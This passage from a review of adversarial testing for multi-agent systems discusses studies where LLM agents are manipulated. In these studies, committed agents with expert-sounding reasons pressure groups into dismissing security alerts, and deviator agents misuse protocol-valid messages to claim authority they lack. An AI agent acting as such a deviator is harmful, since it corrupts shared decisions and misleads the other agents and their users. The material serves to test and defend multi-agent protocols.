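El Mir and colleagues conclude that cooperation collapsed because the agents reasoned about hidden messages, not because they lacked information. The silent ring supports part of this, since its agents missed some messages and still cooperated perfectly. The evidence that awareness of the limits caused the collapse is much weaker, because the prompts also differed in other ways.

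The prompts that disclosed the limits also included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said, followed by the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" That question alone could make an agent more cautious. The silent prompts left out the question, the number of players, and the past actions of players whose messages the agent could not see.

The first row of the table shows that these differences matter. Every agent could see every message in both conditions, yet cooperation was 70% in one and 100% in the other. In the original game without a deviator, everyone could also see all messages, and cooperation was 77%. Judging from the published prompts, that game differed from the silent version only in stating the number of players, so leaving out the number may have raised cooperation by 23 points.

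The same problem affects a test that combined the star with one deviator. When the deviator was at the edge, the other agents chose stag 28% of the time, compared with 50% when everyone could see all messages. El Mir and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the restricted network made the deviator more damaging. But agents told they were in a star chose stag only 24% of the time with no deviator, so the star and its prompt could account for the whole drop. When the deviator was at the centre, the other agents chose stag 13% of the time, which is better evidence of harm beyond the star's own effect.

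A tester could separate these explanations by varying whether the prompt discloses the limits, asks the question, and states the number of players. Testing every combination requires 2³ = 8 prompts, or 160 short games per network at 20 trials per prompt.

### A committed minority in a group of twelve

Magistrali and Shani studied what happens when deviators keep promoting the same choice. Twelve agents, all running on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, repeatedly judge one security alert. Each round has 12 random pairings. In each pairing, two agents choose whether to escalate or dismiss the alert without seeing each other's current choice, then learn what the other chose. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. The prompt sets a reward of 100 points for matching the partner and a penalty of 50 for differing, so the pressure to conform comes from the instructions.

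After 15 rounds without deviators, the researchers replaced one to six agents with committed agents that always dismissed. In the main tests, each committed agent also gave a fixed, expert-sounding reason.

The group behaved differently from its members even before that replacement. Two borderline alerts differed only in whether a minor record was missing or had arrived late. An agent judging alone dismissed them with probabilities of 0.39 and 0.34. In groups whose members could not see one another's reasons, the probabilities of dismissal were about 0.26 and 0.54, so the gap was several times larger and in the opposite direction. The researchers always listed escalation first in the group tests, so it is unclear whether the result would hold if the order were reversed.

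They also tried to predict the effect of committed agents from the peaceful rounds alone. From the logs, they estimated g(d), the average probability that an agent dismisses when d of its five remembered partners did. If ordinary agents dismiss at rate m and k of the N agents are committed, a remembered choice is a dismissal with probability

φ = (k + (N − k)m) / N.

The forecast is the value of m that reproduces itself:

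m = Σ_d C(5, d) φ^d (1 − φ)^(5−d) g(d), for d from 0 to 5.

With four committed agents, the forecast rate was 0.654 and the measured rate was 0.658. At the forecast rate, φ is about 0.77, so the committed agents raise the share of dismissals in the others' memories from 65% to 77%. With two committed agents, the forecast was 0.599 and the measured rate was 0.606. With five, they were 0.680 and 0.685.

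These errors are small, but the researchers only required the forecasts to come within 0.05, and a constant guess of 0.65 would also have passed. In later tests with up to 48 agents, the forecasts stayed within 0.05 but were usually slightly too high. The method could still give a tester an inexpensive early estimate of how strongly a group will amplify pressure.

Magistrali and Shani call a group captured when at least 75% of the ordinary agents' latest choices are dismissals for three rounds in a row. With four runs for each number of committed agents and 20 rounds of pressure, the results were:

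| Committed agents among the 12 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the group was captured | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The dip at five is partly due to rounding. With four committed agents, 6 of the 8 others have to dismiss to meet the criterion, but with five, 6 of the 7 others do. A group can also meet the criterion without any committed agents, because its choices fluctuate. This happened in one of eight peaceful runs in one set of tests and three of eight in another. A count of captured groups therefore means little without the same count from peaceful groups that ran for the same length of time.

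### Arguments, rules and visible reasons

Magistrali and Shani measured persuasion separately by comparing committed agents that gave a reason for dismissing the alert with committed agents that dismissed it silently. With three committed agents and the ordinary agents' reasons hidden, the silent agents raised the dismissal rate by 7 percentage points, and those that gave a reason raised it by 21. The silent condition had only four runs and the other had eight, but the difference is large.

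A clear rule protected the group much better in another test, where the prompt required agents to escalate any alert with a missing audit record. The group dismissed such an alert about 1.1% of the time, both without committed agents and with six silent ones. With six that argued, the rate rose to 4.9%. No group was captured, but a fourfold increase could matter a lot for a protocol that tolerates almost no violations, and a test with only silent committed agents would have missed it.

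The researchers also let ordinary agents read one another's reasons. This eliminated the 21-point increase in the test with three committed agents that argued. A later, more careful experiment on a different alert continued each group both with and without six committed agents. It also added a condition that replaced the ordinary agents' reasons with random words of the same total length. Each condition had six runs.

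| What agents saw of one another's reasons | Dismissal rate without committed agents | With six committed agents | Captured runs with six committed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.9% | 69.9% | 6 of 6 |
| Genuine reasons | 62.0% | 64.8% | 6 of 6 |
| Random words | 37.1% | 51.0% | 1 of 6 |

Genuine reasons reduced the effect of the committed agents from 14 points to 2.8. But they also made the groups dismiss more alerts to begin with, so all six groups were still captured, five of them even without committed agents. The random words lowered the dismissal rate by about 19 points compared with no reasons. Any protocol change that adds text to the prompt needs a control like this one, because the extra text may affect behaviour regardless of its meaning.

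The shift did not last. When the researchers replaced the six committed agents with new ordinary ones, the average dismissal rate returned to about its earlier level, whether the pressure had lasted 5 rounds or 30.

All these group results come from one small model. Magistrali and Shani also screened models from the Qwen, Phi and Gemma families but did not run group tests on them, because the models' answers were nearly always fixed at one extreme or changed with the order of the options. A model that always escalates when alone may resist group pressure, or the effect of that pressure may appear only when the alert is less obvious.

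### Matched pairs and final consequences

One bad choice in a stag hunt immediately harms everyone, but in a longer task another agent may catch the problem before it does any damage. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) followed violations through whole tasks in healthcare, finance, logistics, research and travel. The agents used software tools and communicated through Agent2Agent (A2A), the Agent Network Protocol and the Bot Coordination Service, which are standards for finding other agents and exchanging work with them.

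The deviator is an ordinary participant with valid credentials. It cannot break into other agents or forge their identities, and it keeps to the required message formats. It misuses only information it is normally allowed to supply. Liu and colleagues therefore distinguish between whether a message is valid and whether its use is authorised. For example, a payment service may send a valid message saying that a payment is approved, although it has no authority to approve payments.

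They wrote 975 pairs of tasks. Both versions of a pair have the same goal, roles, tools and starting records, and only one property under the deviator's control differs. The pairs cover 13 kinds of violation in each of the three standards, with five scenarios in each of the five fields:

13 × 3 × 5 × 5 = 975.

For each pair that finishes, the researchers record whether the violation succeeds where it first enters the system and, if so, whether it changes the outcome of the task. In one finance example, a coordinator may select the wrong service to report whether a batch of payments has approval, which is a local success for the deviator. If the agent handling the payments then checks the official record and holds the batch, the violation causes no harm.

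Liu and colleagues ran every pair with MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra, which are much newer than most models in the stag hunt study. Local success was often 90% or higher, but the share of local successes that affected the outcome ranged from 7.1% to 100%. The table gives that share for four classes of violation in A2A, where local success was at least 96.9% throughout.

| What the violation affected | MiniMax-M3 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
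|---|---|---|---|
| Which participant an agent believed it was dealing with | 86.4% | 87.5% | 84.9% |
| What a participant could do | 82.1% | 83.3% | 80.7% |
| Where messages or work went | 73.8% | 75.0% | 72.5% |
| How much authority a message carried | 90.5% | 91.7% | 88.9% |

The kind of violation made more difference than the model. Within each row, the models are less than 3 points apart, while the rows differ by about 16 points. The small gaps between models are hard to interpret because some outcomes required judgement, and each model judged its own agents. A model that judged more strictly could therefore get worse results. Using one independent judge for all three models would remove this difficulty.

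The researchers also tested whether an investigator could identify the responsible agents afterwards. They gave a language model two sets of records from the same harmful runs and scored its answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of named agents that were responsible) and recall (the share of responsible agents that were named). The model scored 29.7% with the standards' own logs and 95.5% with records that linked each message to the agents that read it and what they did next. Sanctions that depend on identifying the offender would often fail with the standards' own logs, even if they worked in a simulation where everyone could see who broke the rules.

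Finally, Liu and colleagues added a guard that checks whether a message has the authority for its intended use. In the finance tasks with MiniMax-M3, local success fell from 86.1% to 53.8%, and the share of those successes that affected the outcome fell from 65.5% to 31.2%. However, fewer tasks finished, and both measures leave out any pair in which either version failed to finish. A guard that stalled the most vulnerable tasks could therefore appear more effective than it was, so testers should also report harmful outcomes as a share of all the pairs they started.

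## Repairing the protocol and testing it again

Once a test exposes a weakness, the tester finds out why the attack worked, and the designer changes the rules or retrains the agents. The tester then trains a new adversary against the repaired version, repeats the tests with unfamiliar partners, and measures how much the defence reduces performance when every agent follows the protocol. If any of these tests reveals a new problem, the tester and designer diagnose it and repeat the process.

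The diagnosis helps the designer choose a repair. New rules can fix a fault in the protocol, and retraining may remove a quirk of one trained network, but a group without spare capacity probably needs an extra member.

### Why beating the old attacker proves little

The six agents that give up their turns after one collision let a deviator that claims every step collect 55 units instead of 10. The designer could add a rule that if one agent collides with four or more others in the same round, everyone goes back to claiming their own steps and never yields again. The same deviator would then trigger this rule in the first round and collect only 10 units, so its gain would drop from 45 to 0.

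A new deviator can stay under the limit by colliding with three agents in the first round and the other two in the second. The collisions waste five units, and the two agents it has not yet driven out take one unit each in the first round. The deviator collects the remaining 53 units, for a gain of 43. A retest with only the old deviator would have suggested that the repair had fully solved the problem.

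Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found the same pattern in KataGo, the Go program that had lost to the ring attack. KataGo's developer had started a small share of its practice games from hand-written positions that showed the attack, and the resulting program never lost to the original adversary. The researchers then trained that adversary further against the repaired program, using 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence, and the adversary's win rate rose from 0% to 92%.

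The researchers also took an early version of the adversary, which had not yet learned the ring attack, and trained it against the repaired program. It learned to exploit a different weakness, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, enough for KataGo to play better than any human.

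Resuming the old adversary's training thus takes little compute and can find variants of a known attack, while training a new adversary from scratch may be more likely to find a new kind. A tester with enough compute should do both. In a game as hard as Go, where an untrained adversary would learn little, starting from an early version of the old adversary is a reasonable compromise.

Tseng and colleagues next alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary, and the researchers then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each adversary it practised with. In rounds five, six and eight, the new adversary did poorly even against the version of KataGo it had trained to beat. But the adversary from round nine beat all of those versions, so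 the earlier adversaries probably failed because they got stuck during training. A developer who stopped after one of those rounds might have wrongly concluded that the defence had worked.

A separate adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions, won 81% of games against the final version when that version searched 512 positions per move. Training this adversary took less than 5% as much computing power as training its victim. At 4,096 positions per move, it won only 4% of games, whereas the original adversary had won 97% against the unrepaired program at that setting. The repair therefore made attacks harder but did not prevent them. A tester can report this kind of progress by stating how much training an adversary needs before and after a repair.

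A repair can also test the diagnosis behind it. KataGo's developer had suggested that the ring attack worked because of the program's convolutional network, which analyses the board in small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues trained a player that used a vision transformer instead, but it still lost 78% of games to a retrained adversary. They now suspect the fault comes from learning by self-play, though they have not shown this.

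### Making it worthwhile to resist a cheat

When two of the six agents claim the same unit, the unit is lost, so an agent that resists a cheat gains nothing by doing so. *Learning to Contest*, a single-author preprint by Can Savcı, studies a game with a gentler sharing rule. If m agents claim the unit, each of them receives

g(m) = 1 if m = 1,
g(m) = (1 − c)/m if m ≥ 2.

Here c is the share that a collision wastes, and c = 1 gives the earlier rule. If nobody claims the unit, it goes to the agent that has received the least so far.

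Suppose a deviator claims the unit and the worst-off compliant agent must decide whether to contest it. If that agent yields, it gets 0 and the deviator gets 1. If it contests, each gets (1 − c)/2, which is 0.25 when c is 0.5. Contesting gives the agent more than yielding whenever c is less than 1, and it also takes away most of the deviator's gain. However, it reduces the total from 1 to 1 − c, so agents should contest only when somebody is cheating.

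Savcı measures exploitation by the free-ride factor,

ρ = (N × deviators' total payoff) / (n_dev × everyone's total payoff),

where N is the number of agents and n_dev the number of deviators. With six agents and one deviator, ρ is 1 if the deviator receives a sixth of what the group collects, and 6 if it receives everything.

At one extreme, compliant agents always yield. They waste nothing, but a lone deviator takes every unit and ρ is 6. At the other extreme, everyone always contests, so ρ is 1, but the group wastes a share c of the resource even when nobody cheats. Under a good policy, agents must work out from the others' behaviour whether anyone is cheating, and contest only as much as necessary.

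Savcı trained a neural network to do this in games of 100 steps with up to two deviators. Its inputs are how much each agent has collected and how often each has claimed. Its reward is the average payoff of the compliant agents minus the standard deviation of their payoffs. It was trained against a growing pool of adversaries, each of which had learned to exploit an earlier version of the network. The table shows the results for six agents. The last column comes from a separate set of training runs.

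| Share wasted in a collision (c) | Efficiency if everyone always contests | Trained policy's efficiency with a trained deviator | ρ with a trained deviator | ρ with a deviator that always claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 88% | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 88% | 1.36 | 1.72 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 83% | 1.51 | 2.29 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 96% | 1.20 | 3.93 |

When nobody deviated, the trained policy was at least 97% efficient. That part of the task is fairly easy, because unclaimed units automatically go to the neediest agent, so compliant agents only have to learn not to claim.

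### Why the audit needs two kinds of deviator

The trained deviator in Savcı's audit hardly claimed anything until the last quarter of the game, when it claimed about 65% of the time, with little time left for retaliation. The Learned Deviator in Diplomacy also waited until sanctions could no longer hurt it much. The low ρ in these tests therefore shows that the policy deters a deviator that responds to punishment. Savcı separately tested a deviator that always claims, because it does not respond to punishment.

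The two deviators also do different kinds of harm, but ρ doesn't show this because it measures shares. With c at 0.9, the trained deviator collected about 1.20 × 96/6 = 19.2 units, a small gain over the 16.7 for complying.

The deviator that always claims probably made a loss. Since it contests every unit, the other five can together receive at most 5/6 of 0.1 units per step, or 8.3 units over the whole game. In a run with ρ = 3.93, the deviator's share would be 3.93/6, or 65.5%, which leaves 34.5% for the others. If 34.5% is at most 8.3 units, the group collected at most about 24 and the deviator about 16, slightly less than it would have earned by complying. (The published figure averages five training runs, so the deviator may have profited in some of them.)

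The compliant agents lose far more, averaging at most 1.7 units each instead of 16.7, and no policy could get them more under this sharing rule. An adversary trained to maximise its own payoff has little reason to behave this way, but a saboteur or a broken agent might. Protecting the compliant agents from this behaviour would require controlling who can access the resource.

The policy also performs badly against a single deviator in larger groups. When Savcı increased the group from 6 agents to 24 without further training, with one deviator and c at 0.9, ρ rose to 8.8. In a large group, one deviator hardly changes the averages the network relies on. With 48 agents, the others barely reacted for about 30 steps, while the deviator collected whole units. When the number of deviators grew in proportion to the group, the policy worked about as well as before or better.

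Adding a signal for the most suspicious single agent reduced ρ from 20.2 to 6.9 in the group of 48. Some of the remaining exploitation is unavoidable when c is high. If the others take L steps to notice a cheat in a game of T steps, Savcı estimates that

ρ ≈ N·L / (L + (T − L)(1 − c)).

For 48 agents, 100 steps and c = 0.9, this gives about 4.4 even if they notice after a single step.

Savcı also tried other sharing rules. In one, the richest claimer wins the unit, so the worst-off agent gains nothing by contesting it. The policy failed almost completely under this rule, with ρ at about 5.5.

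At c = 1, where contesting also gains nothing, simple hand-written rules did better than the trained policy. The rules tracked each agent's claim rate and reliably retaliated against cheats, which held ρ at 1.0 with no loss of efficiency. The trained policy retaliated less reliably and left ρ at about 1.8. Retraining is therefore not always the best repair, although permanent retaliation would waste a lot at lower values of c, where collisions still leave something to share.

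### One adversary, a varied set or a growing pool

Savcı found no clear difference between training against one learning adversary, against four, and against a growing pool, though all three worked better than training against a fixed script. Agents in this game can only claim or yield, which may limit how much styles of attack can differ.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues found in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* that the choice matters more in StarCraft. Their attackers can briefly take control of team members and make them choose the action their own networks rate lowest. The number of attacks per battle is limited, and the limit was eight during training on the map below.

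The ROMANCE method keeps an archive of attackers that are both effective and different from one another. When a new attacker behaves too much like one already in the archive, the method keeps only one of the two. The table shows the percentage of battles each team won, by training method.

| What the team trained against | No attack | Eight attacks | Fourteen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attackers | 92.8 | 26.7 | 2.8 |
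| Random attacks | 98.0 | 48.3 | 10.0 |
| One learning attacker | 96.4 | 56.1 | 18.6 |
| A set of learning attackers | 98.1 | 64.1 | 14.0 |
| A varied archive (ROMANCE) | 97.9 | 81.6 | 41.5 |

The teams that trained against attackers perform similarly when there is no attack. They differ under attack, and the differences grow when the attacker exceeds the limit the teams trained with. The comparison favours ROMANCE, though, because the attackers in the last two columns came from extra runs of ROMANCE. These attackers were new to every team but resembled those in ROMANCE's archive. They had also trained against other teams, so the test does not show how ROMANCE would fare against an adversary trained specifically to beat it.

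Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, get variety by sorting adversaries according to how much harm they do. They first measure the team's normal reward, V_max, and its reward under the worst attack, V_min. The severity of an adversary that reduces the reward to V is

η = (V_max − V) / (V_max − V_min).

BATPAL measures an adversary's severity as the damage it does divided by the damage the worst attack does. If a team normally earns 100 and the worst attack leaves it with 20, an adversary that leaves it with 60 has a severity of 0.5. BATPAL divides this scale into four bands and trains an adversary to do as much damage as it can within each. The team learns at the same time and estimates from its observations which kind of adversary it faces.

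The mild bands matter because a team that prepares only for the worst attack may respond poorly to a lesser one. On the StarCraft map that Yuan and colleagues used, BATPAL won 72% of battles against an unfamiliar adversary trained to minimise the team's reward, while the best of three earlier defences won 35%. But two of those defences did better than BATPAL against its own mildest adversary, winning 84% and 79% of battles to its 66%.

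Kazari and Dán also trained a team against four varied adversaries that did not change during its training. This team won only 42% of battles against the same unfamiliar adversary. Against another, which caused damage while trying to look normal, it won 14%, compared with 52% for BATPAL. It did this poorly even though it had practised with adversaries made by the same method as these test opponents. But its adversaries differed from BATPAL's in other ways besides being fixed, so the experiment does not prove that continual adaptation made the difference. In a simpler navigation game, the gap between the two teams was much smaller.

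### Checking that the repair carries over

A defence against one kind of disturbance may not help with another. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report 82,620 experiments with robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids. They disturbed the agents' observations, actions or physical environment. Agents that coped well with one of these disturbances did not reliably cope with the others. Success against a mild disturbance to every agent also did not predict success against a strong disturbance to one.

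A protocol repaired to handle broken promises still needs separate tests with lost messages and faulty clocks. Testers should also vary how many agents misbehave, because a group may withstand small lapses by everyone but not persistent cheating by one member.

Li and colleagues distinguish robustness (performance during a disturbance) from resilience (recovery afterwards). Suppose one of the six roster agents claims every step for 30 steps and then complies. If the others never yield, everyone collects their usual share for the rest of the game. If the others give up for good after the first collision, 25 of the last 30 units go unused. A test that ends with the attack would not measure this difference.

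The study also found that choosing the best training settings for each task improved robustness by about 35% on average, without any training against adversaries. A designer who retrains agents against an adversary and changes other settings at the same time cannot tell which change helped. For a fair comparison, the designer can retrain a second group with the same settings and amount of practice but no adversary.

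### Coalitions, and the price of defence

A defence can defeat every attacker and still leave its users badly off. In *Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Threats in Mixed-Motive Societies*, Kretchmer and Crandall studied this problem in the Junior High Game, where ten players try to become popular over 30 rounds. Each player starts with a popularity of 100 and receives tokens every round, which they can keep to protect themselves, give to other players to raise those players' popularity, or use to steal popularity. Tokens from popular players have more effect.

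Two of the players are thieves that follow a script. In the first round they keep all their tokens, which lets them recognise each other. After that, both attack the weakest of the other players. The two thieves can destroy the other eight one by one if the eight fail to coordinate.

The researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to adjust the other players' behaviour over 200 generations, always with two thieves present. Some players trained with partners drawn at random from the evolving population, some with copies of themselves, and some with a mixture of both. The table shows results for players that could not send messages.

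| Training partners | Players' final popularity, with thieves | Thieves eliminated | Players' final popularity, without thieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81 | 96% | 123 |
| Exact copies | 149 | 93% | 283 |
| Half copies, half random | 136 | 96% | 240 |

Players from all three kinds of training eliminated about the same number of thieves. But players trained with random partners defended themselves by barely cooperating, keeping 81% of their tokens in the games with thieves. They stayed cautious when there were no thieves, and ended with less than half the popularity of players trained with copies. Training with copies seems to have helped players learn to fight the thieves together and then go back to giving.

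When thieves were present, letting players send messages raised the final popularity of those trained with copies from 149 to 181. Without thieves, their popularity fell slightly, from 283 to 265. Kretchmer and Crandall also tested a mechanism they call fear, which was meant to make players respond to threatening groups, but it made little difference by itself.

This evidence is limited because the thieves followed the same script in training and in the tests. Nobody trained a new coalition to beat the finished players, and the Go results suggest that one might succeed. In the tests with unfamiliar partners, players trained with copies of themselves met agents tuned to behave like people. Both groups often prospered, but in some games a few of the human-like agents became powerful and wiped out the rest. The trained players often could not stop them without messages.

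The study also lacks a group that evolved in the same way without thieves, so we can't tell how much cooperation the players lost by preparing for an attack. A designer could weigh that loss against how often attacks are likely to happen. Suppose a defence takes 2 units from a group in every game and saves it 20 in a game with an attack. On average, the group benefits only if attacks occur in more than one game in ten.

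### What a test report should state

A reader should be able to tell from the report which version passed, which tests it passed, and how hard the tester tried to break it. The report should state:

- The exact rules and agents under test, including any model version and prompt, and every change since the previous test.
- The promise under test, with the number of deviators it allows, what they know, whether they may work together, and the limits on their gain and on everyone else's loss.
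- The average and lowest payoffs of compliant agents, the deviation gain and the efficiency for each kind of co-player, in the original units as well as in any rescaled score.
- The same payoffs and efficiency when nobody deviates, before and after the repair.
- The reward, access, starting point and training budget of each adversary, and whether its training began after the last change to the protocol.
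- The number of training runs for the adversaries and for the compliant agents, with the failed runs and the uncertainty in each result.
- How the same search for attacks performed against a version with a known flaw.
- Which co-players the designers had seen or used before, and how many times they had tested against the private ones.
- The group sizes and numbers of deviators in the tests, and how well the group recovered after the deviation stopped.
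- Every attack that still works, with a description clear enough for someone else to repeat it.
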